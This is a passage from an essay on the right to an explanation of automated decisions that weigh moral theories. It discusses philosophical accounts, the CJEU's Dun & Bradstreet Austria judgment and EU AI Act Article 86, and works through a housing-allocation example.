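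Her argument fits hospitals and transplant networks well, since a dying patient can't go elsewhere, but it fits poorly for a donor using the Moral Parliament Tool, who can close the page. It also affects when an explanation is due. If explanations are meant to help people advocate for themselves, the hospital should explain FROBO's priorities before there is a fire, while patients and their families can still argue for different ones.

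*No right to an explanation*, a forthcoming philosophy article, argues that in most cases people have no right to an explanation. The rights it rejects include a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision and a right based on *public reason*, the idea that power must be justifiable to citizens who disagree about fundamental values.

One obvious objection to Vredenburgh's argument is that explanations take time, but this objection is much stronger against explaining every decision than against explaining the rule. A hospital that explained every decision as thoroughly as the researchers at 412 Food Rescue explained participants' models to them would have less time for treatment. To explain the rule, an engineer needs to write down only once why deontology's preference for the patient scored 3.

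In *What we owe to decision-subjects*, Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) look for a different basis, noting that no explanation of why transparent systems are morally better has won wide acceptance. They propose that decision-makers owe *duties of consideration* to the people they decide about. These duties are both epistemic, concerning what a decision-maker knows or finds out, and practical, concerning how she acts on it. They argue that using an automated system sometimes violates these duties, and that this counts heavily against opaque systems.

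The proposal focuses on how the decision-maker treated the person beforehand rather than on what she hears afterwards. That helps with people who can't ask for or follow an explanation, such as the unconscious patient, young children and diabetics who never learn that a robot let the insulin burn. A hospital can fail to consider these people properly even though they can't advocate for themselves.

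It also gives the mother in the north a complaint that no explanation could remove. If the board adopted variance scaling without noticing that the bank option could decide the result, its members did not understand how their procedure treated her child's interests. They may have read every number and still not have given those interests due consideration. On this view, a balancing procedure should be transparent first of all to the people who use it. That seems right, and designers often overlook this requirement when they think of transparency as something for outsiders.

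### Knowing what is right and understanding why

The board would lack what Alison Hills calls *moral understanding* in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), a grasp of why something is right or wrong. In one of her cases, Eleanor enjoys meat but realises that eating it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking them through, she asks a reliable friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Hills allows that Eleanor may now know that it is wrong, but she does not understand why.

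Hills treats understanding why an act is wrong as a set of abilities. A person who understands this can follow someone else's explanation and give one in her own words. She can also work out the verdict from the reasons, both in this case and in similar ones. Hills thinks these abilities matter because they let people justify themselves to others and do the right thing for the right reasons.

A board that pays for the treatment because it has the highest total is in Eleanor's position. At best, it knows from a reliable source that it should pay. A good procedure may be enough to make the decision reasonable, but it isn't enough when the mother asks for a justification, since the board can only refer her to the total. The board also couldn't tell her what it would do in a slightly different case without recalculating.

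Hills was writing about people who act on moral advice, not people affected by a decision, so her argument doesn't directly show that the mother is owed understanding. But it suggests testing whether she can predict and explain the new decision when a detail of the case changes, which is a better test than whether she can repeat the explanation. Olive could probably pass. Once she knew that Adam's shorter distance had decided the order, she would expect to come first if their hospitals were equally far away.

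Moral uncertainty makes the explanation harder to give, because a board that hedges between two theories doesn't fully accept either theory's reason. But the board could still say, "We weren't sure whether keeping a promise to one patient matters more than protecting many children, and we thought that breaking the promise would be the worse mistake." Anyone can understand that reason and disagree with it. This explanation would be true only if the board had compared the mistakes itself, instead of leaving the comparison to a scaling rule.

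In *A Matter of Principle?*, Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling (2025) criticise two common targets for AI alignment: following the user's intentions, and being helpful, honest and harmless. They argue that neither takes seriously the need to justify a system's conduct to the people it affects, who want different things from it and hold different beliefs about value. They propose aligning AI with principles that come out of a process that treats people's competing claims fairly.

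This would allow someone to accept a weight without accepting the theory behind it. A believer in absolute duties will never agree that utilitarianism deserves 0.6, but she might accept 0.6 as the outcome of a process that gave her side a fair hearing, as people accept laws they voted against. This is close to what Robinson calls a compromise solution, and it suits weights that represent shares of a population. It offers less support to a board that publishes its own credence of 0.51, because the townspeople had no part in forming that credence. A fair process for setting weights also does not excuse an arbitrary scale. If townspeople agreed on 0.51 without knowing how the clinic would normalise the scores, they would not have agreed to the exchange rate that decided the case.

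### When the demand for reasons makes the reasons worse

All these views treat more explanation as an improvement, but the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures that it can make things worse. People who know that everything they write will become public may write less truthfully, and employers may write bland, uninformative references.

Nguyen's *Transparency is Surveillance* develops O'Neill's criticism and draws a bleaker conclusion. Experts often act for reasons that outsiders can't follow. If they must justify everything to the public, they may invent a more accessible reason, which is the deception O'Neill worries about. Or they may act only on reasons they can explain to the public, which is honest but keeps them from using their full expertise. Nguyen calls this *epistemic intrusion*. He makes a similar argument about *intimate reasons*, which make sense only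 to people who share a certain background or experience. Transparency also exposes bias and corruption, so he doesn't conclude that experts should work in secret. He thinks trust and transparency are both necessary, even though they conflict.

A transplant doctor might notice from long experience that a patient is frailer than her test results suggest. If the doctor has to defend every decision with a published score, she may learn to ignore what she sees. A hospital that has to publish a scoring table may likewise prefer factors that are easy to score, such as distance, to harder ones, such as how much a patient trusts the nurses who know her. O'Neill's worry applies to the engineer too. She may type 3 because it makes the robot behave as her manager wants, then justify the number in writing with an argument about rescuers and abandonment.

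Nguyen's argument is strongest where experts know more than the public. A doctor knows more about frailty, and the people who built the Munich planner know more about collisions. It is much less clear that an engineer knows more than a patient about how wrong it is to break a promise. A designer can plausibly say that her reason for a medical estimate is too technical for outsiders, but people have good grounds for suspicion if she says the same about her reason for putting a promise above a vaccination. It would be sensible to require designers to give reasons the public can follow for the weights and the scale, and to leave experts more freedom over factual estimates.

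The division won't be exact. Clatterbuck and colleagues tried something like it in the healthcare parliament, and the experts still had to decide whether "worse off" meant poorest or sickest. Nurses and firefighters may also have developed a moral sensitivity over years that they can't fully put into words and that a written table wouldn't capture. Review boards like the one for lung patients partly address this, because a doctor can argue for something the score leaves out.

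### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The law has to set a standard even while philosophers disagree. The main European judgment on what to explain is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union. The case began when a mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman called CK in the judgment. Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-rating company, had used an automated assessment and concluded that she wasn't creditworthy.

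The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to give CK meaningful information about the logic involved, as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires. The company challenged the order in court, claiming that a trade secret excused it from telling her anything more. It had already told her that certain socio-demographic data about her had received "equal weighting". In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that this was not enough for her to understand how the company had arrived at her score.

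The ruling favoured CK, but she received no further information, because the Vienna authority responsible for enforcing it thought the company had already done enough. She then went to the Administrative Court in Vienna, which appointed an expert. The expert said that the company should disclose at least the data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had given her on each factor, and the intervals within which different data got the same value. To let her check these, it should also provide a list of scores from the six months before and after hers. There was particular reason to check, because the information the company had given her indicated a very good credit standing, while its assessment had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

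The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what counts as meaningful information and how far trade secrets could limit it. On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice held that people have a "genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism works and of its result. The company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, concisely and in a form the person can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this requirement, and the company must meet it even when the calculation is complex. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell her to what extent different data would have changed the result.

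The GDPR gives people the right to express their view of a solely automated decision and to contest it. The Court reasoned that these rights don't fully protect people who can't first understand the reasons for the decision. It therefore requires an explanation that people can understand and use to contest the decision, and it does not treat disclosure of the formula as a substitute. This partly supports the critics of weighting, because even a complete formula may not explain a decision to the person it affects. It also supports the defenders, because the Court suggested the same remedy they do, which is to change one input and look at the result.

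The Court rejected the Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. A company that wants to withhold protected information must give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the competing rights and decides how much the person may see. The same applies to other people's data. A European patient in Olive's position could not demand Adam's medical records, but a judge could examine them and decide what she needed to know.

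### The AI Act's right and its starting date

The GDPR right that CK relied on concerns decisions based solely on automated processing. (In the *SCHUFA* case of 2023, the Court had held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender draws heavily on it.) The EU's AI Act adds a right that also covers decisions in which a person uses a system's output. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, on the European Commission's information site, gives the current text. The right has these limits:

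- The system must be one of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers areas such as employment, credit and access to essential services. Systems for critical infrastructure are on the list, but Article 86 excludes them.
- The decision must have legal effects or affect the person similarly significantly, in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.
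- The right applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it, so it fills gaps that the GDPR leaves.

A person who qualifies can ask the organisation that used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

Many of the people affected by balancing procedures would not qualify for an explanation. Annex III includes systems that set priorities for emergency services and emergency patients, so a dispatcher's program for choosing between fires might count, but autonomous cars fall under vehicle-safety laws in a different annex. The clinic's table might not be an AI system, because the Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. Yet a hand-written table would be the easiest kind of system to explain. It also isn't clear that a diabetic is "subject to" a decision about which room a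 robot enters, even if she dies because of it.

The right in Article 86 appears to have begun on 2 August 2026, though the starting date is unclear. The Austrian social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025) gave consumers that date before the law changed. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed several parts of the Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that 2 August 2026 is still the general starting date for provisions without a date of their own. The amended list of dates, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, contains no separate date for Article 86.

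However, the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk don't apply until 2 December 2027. The most natural reading is that Article 86 is formally in force but will have little or no effect before then, since no system is yet legally in the category it depends on. No official guidance seems to have settled this.

Under the amended rules, the Act will cover a high-risk system already on the market before December 2027 only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. So a private hospital could apparently keep using an older triage system without owing anyone an explanation under Article 86, although the GDPR might still require one.

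*Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from BEUC, the European federation of consumer organisations, argues that the standard from CK's case should also guide Article 86. Both laws refer to "meaningful" information or explanations, and in both, the explanation helps people use other rights. BEUC wants guidelines that tell organisations to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and to give reasons quickly if they refuse one. That would help people who don't know there is anything to ask about. However, these recommendations come from a campaigning organisation, and courts may not follow them.

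### The judgment applied to weighted theories

No court seems to have applied *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* to a system that weighs moral theories, so its consequences for such a system are a matter of inference. Suppose a housing association lets a program decide which of two households gets a flat. The program gives utilitarianism a weight of 0.6 and scores each household by how much the flat would improve its members' lives. It gives a duty-based theory a weight of 0.4 and scores each household by how long the association has kept it waiting, with one point for each year:

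| | Weight | Nora | Other household |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0.6 | 5 | 7 |
| Duty | 0.4 | 8 | 6 |
| Weighted sum | | 6.2 | 6.6 |

Nora doesn't get the flat and asks why. If the association replies that it gave utilitarianism a weight of 0.6 and duty 0.4, she learns about as much as CK did from "equal weighting". Sending her the formula as well would probably not be enough. The formula is simple, but she still wouldn't know which facts about her the program had used or how they had counted.

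The association would probably meet the standard if it told her that the other household lived in much more crowded conditions, that her eight years of waiting had counted in her favour, and that she would have come first with ten. (Nine would have produced a tie.) That explanation is short, and if the association has recorded eight years when she has really waited eleven, she knows what to dispute.

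The explanation also has to describe the procedure the association actually applied. A plausible paragraph that a program generates afterwards would not meet this standard unless it matched that procedure, and neither would a label such as "60% utilitarian" from a separate classifier.

Nora is less certain to learn the moral weights. She would also have got the flat if the weight of utilitarianism had been below 0.5. That may be what she most wants to know, since it shows that she lost because of a moral judgement about which people could reasonably differ. But the Court's suggestion concerns changes in the person's own data, and the association could tell her about the ten years without mentioning the weights. The Court's "principles" are those by which a company uses personal data, not theories of right and wrong.

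There is still a good argument that the association should tell Nora. The Court ties the explanation to the right to contest the decision, and she can't contest a moral priority if she doesn't know that it decided her case. On that reading, the association would have to say in plain words that it puts relieving hardship somewhat above rewarding patience, and that she would have got the flat under the opposite priority. The judgment requires the association to explain what it did, but doesn't clearly require it to show that the weights were right. Vredenburgh's normative explanation would also have to include the reason for choosing 0.6.
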